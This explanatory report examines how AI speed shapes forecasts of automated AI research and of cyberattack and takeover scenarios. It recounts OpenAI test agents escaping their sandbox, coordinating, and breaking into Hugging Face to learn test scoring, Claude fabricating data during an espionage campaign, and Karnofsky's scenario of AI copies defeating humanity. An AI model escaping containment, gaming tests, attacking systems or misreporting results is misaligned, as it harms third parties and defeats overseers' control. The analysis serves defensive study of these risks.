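AI research involves little of the growing, building and shipping that slows down a biology project. Researchers mostly think, write code and wait for computers to run their experiments. The AI systems they produce can also do some of the next round of research. Scenario writers therefore often give speed a larger role in AI research than in any other field.

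In these scenarios, the number of AI copies a company runs and the speed of each determine how much research labour it has. Labour and computing power together determine how fast its algorithms improve. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which supply more or better labour. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much progress extra labour can produce without extra computing power, and whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

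### AI 2027's multipliers

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over its research. The scenario measures the speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of weeks the company would need without recent AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capable models from the same computing power.

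AI 2027 puts the multiplier on OpenBrain's research pace at 4 in March 2027, when the company has a "superhuman coder", and at 10 by the middle of the year. It reaches 50 in the autumn with a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 at the end of the year with superintelligence. The multiplier does not measure how fast a model thinks. The two are easy to confuse in the autumn stage because the scenario's compute forecast also puts thinking speed at 50 times the human rate.

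The multipliers also cover only algorithmic progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario, attributes about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. On that estimate, a multiplier of 50 makes overall AI progress only about 25 times as fast.

The definition of a superhuman coder includes a speed requirement. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5 per cent of its computing power, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that this refers to the time taken to finish a task, so the agents need not write or think 30 times as fast. The speed figure is therefore a raw ratio of coding times, measured against an elite human, and it excludes the time experiments take to run.

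### How 30 becomes 5

The agents also outnumber the human coders and are better than most of them, so Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the coding part of research goes about 100 times as fast. Coding then takes almost no time, but the company still has to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Most of the remaining gain comes from using fast coding to get more out of the same computers.

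| Effect of fast coding | Guessed effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| The most important project can use all the computing power for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Agents catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Agents share blind spots because they are copies of each other | 0.8 to 1 times |

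The first effect is the largest. A team that normally gets a fifth of the company's computing power couldn't make full use of the rest, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving a human team all the computing power would make its project only 1.5 times as fast, but that with a superhuman coder the project would go about five times as fast.

Multiplying the guesses gives a speed-up of 5.8, rounded down to 5. Coding 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 would hardly change the result, since coding takes almost no time even at 100 times the speed.

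### How 30 becomes 25

The next stage, the superhuman AI researcher, is as good as the company's best human at all of AI research and must meet the same 30-fold requirements for speed and numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that every member of staff works 30 times as fast. The company's computers don't speed up, so each person has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own working time.

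Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls to estimate how much having less computing power slows research. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60 per cent of their usual pace with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, because they thought research at leading companies needed more computing power, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth. A thirtyfold speedup at 22 per cent efficiency makes research about seven times faster overall.

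They then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity. The result is 26, and they settle on 25. The 30-fold increase in speed therefore raises the estimate more than the 30-fold increase in the number of researchers does, by a factor of 7 compared with 3.

The result depends on the polls at least as much as on the speed. Using the six researchers' figure of 60 per cent would raise the factor from 7 to about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried two other methods. One started from a survey that asked five current or former employees of AI companies to imagine having 30 copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast. After adjustments, it gave a multiplier of 24. The other, a list of guesses like the one for the superhuman coder, gave 417, which they rejected as too high. All three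 methods assume the same speed, but their results differ 17-fold.

After this stage, speed contributes little to the rising multiplier. For the next stage, a superintelligent AI researcher, the speed requirement stays at 30 while the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The whole increase comes from better "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and learn the right lessons from them. In another small survey, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated that a company would progress about 3.25 times as fast if all its staff had the taste of its best researchers rather than average taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply that gain twice to get a factor of about ten.

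### From multipliers to dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn a multiplier into a date by first estimating how long people would need to get from one stage to the next without AI help or more computing power. They then divide that time by a multiplier that rises along the way. Their forecast uses slightly different multipliers from those in the scenario.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Multiplier in the forecast | Time to next stage without AI | Time to next stage with AI |
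|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | | |

The forecast puts the whole sequence at about a year. The poll figure of 40 per cent can be used to estimate how that would change at a different speed. Staff who work ten times as fast with the same computers make 10 × 0.4, or four times, the progress. If the AI systems finished tasks three times as fast as people instead of 30 times, a tenfold cut in speed, the multipliers would fall by a factor of only about four, and the sequence would take about four years. That would give governments and companies much longer to respond.

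The estimates of human time are far less certain. The forecast gives an 80 per cent range of 2.3 to 380 years for people to complete the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher without AI help. At the high end, even a multiplier of 100 would leave nearly four years of work.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has since replaced its forecasting method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons to forecast when AI will automate coding, then models how quickly AI systems acquire research taste. The model's main coding milestone is an "automated coder" that could replace a project's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as humans. Its new superhuman researcher doesn't have to be that fast either, and only has to match the best people.

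Speed now enters the model mostly as part of total coding labour. The model takes roughly the square root of this total, because adding workers in parallel gives diminishing returns. A hundred times as much coding labour therefore counts as the same coders working ten times as fast. If an operator speeds up each copy instead of running more copies, the square root may understate the benefit, since a faster copy doesn't have to coordinate with anyone.

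The model then combines coding labour with the computing power available for experiments. As coding improves, experiments become the bottleneck, and further gains in coding speed up research less and less. Even with unlimited coding labour, the modellers' 90 per cent range for the speed of research runs from 2 to about 200 times the usual pace.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the old one. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI assistance before that stage. The old model implicitly assumed that improvements don't get harder to find, so if AI doubled the pace of research, progress would stay twice as fast forever. Another year comes from counting experiments as an input, since the old model counted only labour for this period. None of the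 changes it lists lowers the estimate of how fast AI systems work.

A fast take-off in the new model usually requires a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Such a singularity occurs in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, though growing computing power can still sustain progress.

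According to a comment published with *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reliable trend in "uplift", the factor by which AI raises coders' productivity, would be significantly better evidence than METR's time horizons. In August 2026, AI Futures Project added forecasts based on uplift and on AI companies' revenue. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, 3 and 5 after three doublings. In the full model, the doublings get faster as AI automates a growing share of coding tasks, but AI Futures Project says the trend is still roughly exponential when full automation is far off.

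METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes the same approach with fewer parts and deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The date is close to the AI Futures Model's, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on that model's extra complexity. But the two aren't independent, because METR based its model on the AI Futures Model.

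### Forethought and the software intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without extra computing power, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends on r, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI systems' ability to find them.

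Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson estimated r at 2 in 2022 and at 1.2 in later work. He also gave about a 50 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress three years of normal progress into one. Kokotajlo and Lifland think r is higher. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to match an older one, which they say undervalues algorithms that can do things the old ones never could. They compare this to asking how many years of study a human chess champion would need to match the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities, but they think that is too little. Neither side has directly measured the value of new abilities.

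AI Futures Project has a formula that converts r into the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before. The table applies it to an example in which the first doubling takes six months. The comparison is approximate because slightly different quantities double in the three cases.

| Estimate, with computing power fixed | Each doubling's length compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
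|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 0.7 | 19 months |
| Davidson's r of 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| AI Futures Model, median case with taste only | 1.2 | 13 years |

If AI systems worked twice as fast and experiments didn't hold them back, every time in the last column would halve, but the middle column would stay the same. Speed determines how long an explosion takes, but it affects whether one happens only if the systems keep getting faster as they improve. Making up the difference between the first and last rows would take an eightfold increase in speed.

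AI Futures Project also criticises Davidson and Houlden for converting every improvement into an equivalent number of parallel workers, and considers the quality of research taste a more natural unit. In this conversion, a workforce that is ten times faster should count as 100 times as many workers under the square-root rule, so a modeller who counted it as ten times as many would underestimate its effect.

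### Whether experiments set the pace

Experiments can hold back a fast researcher in two ways. A company may have too few chips to run all the experiments its researchers want, or each experiment may take weeks even with plenty of chips. More computing power relieves the shortage but doesn't always shorten an experiment. The AI Futures Model includes only the shortage of computing power, and Kokotajlo says he wants to think more about limits on how fast a sequence of steps can go. Such limits matter most in scenarios with very fast thinkers.

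One reason to expect a tight limit is that companies already use so much of their computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10 per cent. But the estimate doesn't show whether a company could run fewer experiments if it chose them better.

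Another reason is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real progress worked this way, even infinitely fast researchers would soon run out of useful work.

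Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments limit progress, but they reject the simplest argument from Amdahl's law, that the steps AI can't speed up set a fixed limit on the pace of research. An AI system that chose much better experiments would need fewer of them. If each experiment produced three times as much progress, research could go three times as fast even if no step took less time. This is a good answer, but it relies on AI systems' judgment rather than their speed. Their evidence for how much better judgment would help is the opinions of a handful of researchers.

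Another argument against a hard limit is historical. A few years ago, leading companies had perhaps a hundredth of the computing power they had later, yet hiring more researchers would probably still have helped them. If so, their later computing power should support far more research labour before it runs short. But the argument is weaker if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, because a company with 100 times the computing power may then not be able to run many more experiments.

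Only one study, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, has tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. It used changes in wages and the price of computing power at AI companies. The data suggested that labour could replace computing power if the kind of experiment stayed the same, but not if experiments had to keep up with the size of the largest models. A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment, or asking research managers what they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

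### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI's contribution to AI research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition is that three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

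The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The response of capability is about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. The gain in research productivity from each extra point therefore has to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

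Cunningham and colleagues estimate that since early 2025 the actual gain in engineers' productivity has been no more than about 9 per cent for each point that models' scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude, which works out to 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, they would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

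At 9 per cent, models built with algorithms twice as efficient would multiply research effort by about 1.5. The loop needs a factor of 2 to sustain its own acceleration, so for now it only speeds up research. Companies can still progress quickly by adding chips and staff.

However, the 9 per cent is an average, and the recent figure may be higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out sustained acceleration in the near future. They also stress that the inputs are uncertain and that the model could be wrong.

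This condition has no separate term for thinking speed. If a company bought chips that ran its agents twice as fast, research would go faster, but its response to each extra point of capability wouldn't necessarily change. Speed would strengthen the loop only if more capable models were also regularly faster. The standard speed of leading models has hardly risen since 2023, so there is little recent evidence of that pattern.

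### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published different measures of how much AI contributes to their research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures show heavy use of AI. But Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code can rise much faster than finished work, and computing power is an input to research, so it doesn't measure results either.

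Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a project with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The comparison is relevant to research taste, which drives the later stages of both AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, but it doesn't show how much faster a project goes when Claude makes the decisions.

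The measures closest to a progress multiplier are more modest. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. In AI 2027's terms, its multiplier roughly hasn't stayed at 2 or above, while the scenario's superhuman coder has a multiplier of 4. OpenAI reported the same month that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human help, so the agents' running times alone would overstate how fast they get such tasks done.

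In one Anthropic test, Claude rewrote a program that trains a language model, and the new version ran 52 times as fast as the original. That figure measures how fast the program runs, not how fast Claude worked, so the score would be the same whether Claude spent ten minutes or a week on the rewrite.

The 52-fold gain does not mean that AI research goes 52 times as fast. The size of the gain depends partly on how inefficient the original program was, and a program that already uses half of its chips' capacity can at most double in speed by using them better. Even a real 52-fold gain may speed up only part of the work, and the time taken by the rest then limits the overall benefit (Amdahl's law).

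## Speed in cyberattack and runaway-agent scenarios

In the research scenarios, speed determines how soon an AI company gets a more capable system. In a cyberattack, defenders are trying to stop the work, so whether a ten-hour operation succeeds can depend on how quickly the target organisation responds. The same applies to AI agents that act against their developer's wishes.

### The race as an inequality

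The harm happens if the operation finishes before the defenders can detect it, decide what to do and act:

H / R + F < D + C + S

On the left, H is the time a skilled person would need for the work and R is the net time ratio, so H / R includes failed attempts. F is the time that faster AI doesn't shorten, such as waiting for an employee to open an email or a human accomplice to approve the next step. On the right, D is the time defenders take to detect the operation, C the time to decide on a response, and S the time to carry it out and stop the harm.

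The attack time and the defenders' response time are both measured from the first action that defenders could notice. If an attacker spends a month reading public information about a company, that month doesn't count toward the attack time, because the company has no chance to respond during it.

Suppose an attack would take a person 20 hours of work, plus one hour of fixed delays, and defenders need six hours in all to respond. An AI attacker wins only if it works more than four times as fast as a person (R > 4). Speed changes the result only if defenders need between 1 and 21 hours. If they needed 30 hours, a human attacker would win too, and if they needed 30 minutes, the fixed delays alone would make any attacker too slow.

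The two sides of the inequality also affect each other. A fast attacker produces more detectable activity, which can shorten D. Most attacks do harm in stages, so a response too late to protect the passwords may still protect the customer records. A modeller therefore has to apply the inequality separately to each harm.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. A handful of the attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

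The report gives times for two parts of the operation. Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review its findings. Claude then spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on review. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long people would have taken to do the same steps, so these figures don't show how Claude's speed compares with a person's. Claude's 80 to 90 per cent share of the work doesn't show this either, since a system working at human pace could do the same share.

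The human decisions belong in F. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. At 20 minutes each, they would add at most two hours. But if the operator slept while one request waited eight hours for an answer, that wait would be longer than either AI phase.

The request rates Anthropic reported are weak evidence of how quickly Claude got through work that requires judgment, because ordinary scanning software also sends requests much faster than a person can. Anthropic first announced a peak of thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which lowered the rate about a thousandfold. Even the corrected figure covers the whole operation, which worked on several targets at once. Three requests a second spread over 30 targets, for example, would be one request every ten seconds at each.

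Some security specialists doubt Anthropic's claim that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* cites Dan Tentler, who questioned why models would cooperate so readily with attackers when they frustrate everyone else. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records of how the attackers used Claude, which outsiders can't check.

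Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, so the net speed ratio was lower than the raw one. Many of these errors were quick to catch, though, because an invalid password fails on the first try.

Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Mapping the operation took another ten days, but Anthropic banned accounts as it found them instead of waiting for the mapping to finish. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown.

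### Twenty hours of expert work

A controlled test can measure how long an attack takes humans, which is missing from the espionage case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. Its 32 steps go from looking around the network to taking full control of it.

AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack exercise, according to The Decoder. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives the estimate as 14 hours. Both figures are estimates, not timings of people who did the exercise. The table shows how long the attack would take at three time ratios.

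| Time ratio | If experts need 20 hours | If experts need 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| 10 | 2 hours | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 50 | 24 minutes | 17 minutes |

If an AI works twice as fast as a human, a security team that starts work in the morning could still stop an attack that began overnight. At 10 times human speed, the attack would be over before the team arrived, and at 50 times it could finish during a meeting. The assumed speed ratio matters much more than whether the attack would take a human 14 or 20 hours.

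Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. AISI reports that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI plots the models' progress against tokens used, not time, so any time ratio for these runs is an assumption. If the ratio is 10, one successful run takes two hours. If failed runs take just as long and the attacker makes one attempt at a time, the newer Mythos would succeed after an average of 1.7 attempts, or about three hours 20 minutes. GPT-5.5 would need an average of 3.3 attempts, or about six hours 40 minutes. Counting failed runs therefore lowers the net ratio from 10 to 6 for Mythos and 3 for GPT-5.5.

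An attacker could avoid much of this delay by running several copies. Three independent runs of the newer Mythos would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success within two hours. Against a real company, though, all three would produce detectable activity on the same network, and a failed run could alert the defenders to the others. AISI's simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the model, so its results describe only the left side of the inequality.

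### How fast defenders are

Human intruders are already fast. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first machine they control to another on the same network. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest case at 51 seconds. A company that needs six hours to respond is already too slow to stop an average human criminal from reaching a second machine. An AI system ten times as fast would get there in about five minutes, which would give it more time to spread before the company responded.

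The race is slower when attackers try to exploit a disclosed flaw in widely used software before organisations fix it. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit such flaws in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Organisations take longer to install the fix. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in equipment at the edge of their networks, and that the median repair took 32 days. These figures predate the models that completed AISI's exercise, and attackers may well be faster now.

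AI can also speed up repairs. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

A patch protects a system only after its operators install it. They may first have to test it, wait for a time when they can shut the system down, or find out that they have the software. If installation takes 32 days, users are still exposed for a month even if writing the patch takes 45 minutes instead of a week. A public patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Automated patching therefore helps most when developers use it before they release the software, or when updates install automatically.

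Speed favours the attacker when success is easy to recognise, failed attempts have few consequences and the response has to go through several people. It favours the defender when software can carry out the whole response, for instance by cutting off an account within seconds of suspicious behaviour. This nearly eliminates decision time, but a false alarm could lock out a legitimate user or stop a hospital's computers. Checking an action before it takes effect is better still, because the check can stop harm before it begins.

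### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

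Some of the agents' tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

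The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, and the times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software store, which they had already taken over | OpenAI found the takeover and shut the store down |
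| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet (00:06) and set up a shared message board | |
| 11 July | Got confidential data from Hugging Face (04:38) and ran their first command there (16:07) | |
| 12 July | Gained wide control of Hugging Face systems; many agents' runs ended | |
| 13 July | Last recovered action (14:14) | Hugging Face cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
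| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert reached OpenAI (12:03), which began stopping the runs (17:37) |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model |

Before OpenAI knew about its own role in the attack, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July.

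About 1,200 agents used the message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, whereas a human group would struggle to recruit hundreds of skilled people in an afternoon. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

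No single agent had to be very fast for this to happen. The messages average fewer than 60 per agent over about five days. According to a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

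One person could type commands at that rate, but not for four and a half days without a break. The true rate was probably higher, because the count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed. According to Hugging Face, the agents were dangerous because they could test more paths and replace failed ones sooner, which left defenders with more evidence to read. Running many agents without breaks could account for much of that, even if each agent did not think much faster than a human.

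### Who was slow, and when

The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after their first command on one of its machines. By hour 25 they had a large private file, and by hour 33 they had copied source code. The last recovered action came in hour 47.

A response within 24 hours would therefore have protected the source code but not prevented the earlier access. The defenders' delay mattered more for that access than the agents' exact speed. The agents could have worked at less than a third of their actual pace and still gained it before Hugging Face cut them off, assuming their runs lasted long enough and the company responded no sooner.

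The agents moved through the network over a weekend, which probably explains part of that delay. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI was much slower, and detection took up almost all of its response time. The agents first accessed the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came eleven and a half days later, on 19 July. Responders began shutting down the runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

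The earlier warnings complicate that reading. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and responders correctly traced the activity to the test but let it continue. On 5 July they found a serious compromise and repaired it, but OpenAI resumed testing two days later. Detection worked both times. The failure was the decision to carry on, which would also have helped agents working at half the speed.

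The agents' speed did matter on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, they read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. They read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. If that step had taken them three times as long, responders would have begun stopping them before they read the secrets.

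### Understanding takes longer than stopping

The recovered part of the attack lasted four and a half days. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended, and Wijk and colleagues published theirs on 26 August, more than six weeks after. The motive also took time to establish. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mostly wanted clues about the scoring.

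Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They still don't know why so many of the attacking agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after that, so human intervention doesn't fully explain why the attack ended.

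AI also shortened the defenders' work. Hugging Face says that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack, and that AI agents analysed records of the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face lost some of that advantage before it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. An organisation that has such a model ready would avoid that delay.

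Defenders can usually stop an attack before they fully understand it, so the time they take to reach full understanding is usually the wrong measure of whether they can respond fast enough. Hugging Face, for example, closed the agents' access without knowing whose they were. But a response based on partial understanding can be incomplete. On 5 July OpenAI repaired the damage it had found, but the leaders of its response didn't yet appreciate that the agents had been communicating. Three days later, agents set up a new message board.

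Part of OpenAI's proposed remedy is to stop relying on people for the fastest decisions. The company already offers customers a system in which another model reviews risky actions before they run. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments on a sample of runs from the incident, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If the result holds up, this review would do more than a faster human response could, because it stops dangerous actions before they run.

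### Could many ordinary minds be enough?

The Hugging Face agents did limited damage and didn't try to survive on their own. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a far worse case in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could cause a catastrophe if there were many of them and they worked together against people. Many other accounts of an AI catastrophe assume a system much more intelligent than any person.

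His argument starts with an estimate that the developer of the first human-level system could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Even if each copy were no cleverer than a capable human, together they could earn or steal money, copy themselves further and recruit human helpers. If they established themselves somewhere that people couldn't easily reach, they could keep building up resources until people could no longer defeat them.

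Karnofsky estimates a quantity of labour, which fewer, faster copies could also supply. Speed would matter more in the early stages, when people could still switch the computers off and the AI systems would have to act before people responded.

The main problem with the numbers is that each copy may need far more computing power than Karnofsky assumed, because human-level systems may need to write very long chains of reasoning or make many attempts at each task. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much, the same hardware would run 300,000 copies instead of 300 million. Jacob Steinhardt forecasts 1.8 million years of work from the computing power of a 2030 training run, which is already less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure.

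A copy of an AI model that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces 4.3 million tokens a day. At $25 per million, the standard price of Claude Opus 4.6, that costs $108 a day, not counting the text it reads.

| Copies | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | $76,000 | $28 million |
| 300,000 | $32 million | $12 billion |
| 300 million | $32 billion | $12 trillion |

At that price, the largest population would cost roughly a tenth of the world's annual economic output. Even if the operator's own costs were a tenth of the price, few organisations and no criminals could afford it. Premium speeds would cost even more.

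The objection is strong against hundreds of millions of hostile copies suddenly appearing, but weaker against smaller numbers. Three hundred thousand skilled workers who never sleep would still be a formidable opponent. The cost per copy could also fall. And if a system did a skilled professional's work for $108 a day, companies might choose to run millions of copies for ordinary business, in which case they would already have paid for the copies before any turned hostile.

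The Hugging Face agents didn't have to pay for their own computing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and the 700 that joined the attack ran on computers it was already paying for. This also made them easier to stop, since OpenAI could shut down the runs. To survive a shutdown, agents would first have to get themselves running on computers that their developer didn't control, and the time this takes should be added to the left side of the inequality.

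## Testing whether the conclusion depends on speed

Comparing attack time with response time gives a yes-or-no answer, but the comparison usually relies on several guessed numbers. A sensitivity analysis varies those numbers to find which ones could change the answer. If a scenario ends the same way whether AI systems work at five or 500 times human speed, readers can act on the conclusion without knowing how fast the systems are.

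### An invented operation

The numbers in this example are invented. A criminal group gives an AI agent a cyber operation that would take skilled people 400 hours of thinking. Defenders need 168 hours to stop it, counted from its first detectable action. The modeller first writes down the conclusion to test, that the operation finishes within those 168 hours. A vaguer conclusion, such as "AI makes attackers dangerously fast", couldn't be tested because no result could contradict it.

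The modeller then lists the inputs and how they combine:

T = H × w / R + F

T is the operation's total time in hours, H is the human time, R is the raw time ratio (the "speed"), and F is the time lost to delays that AI doesn't shorten. The rework factor, w, is all the work the agent does, including failed attempts and repairs, divided by the work in one clean run. The central estimates are a speed of 10, a rework factor of 2 and delays of 72 hours. With a human time of 400 hours, the total is 400 × 2 / 10 + 72, or 152 hours, so the operation finishes 16 hours ahead of the response.

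Each uncertain input also needs a range. For inputs such as speed, the range should be on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is an equal step. The middle of a speed range from 2 to 100 is then about 14, close to the central estimate. On a linear scale, the middle is 51, which would make very high speeds seem typical.

The next step is to vary one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values. The last column gives each input's flip value, which is the value at which the conclusion changes.

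| Input | Central value | Range | Total time over the range | Flip value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
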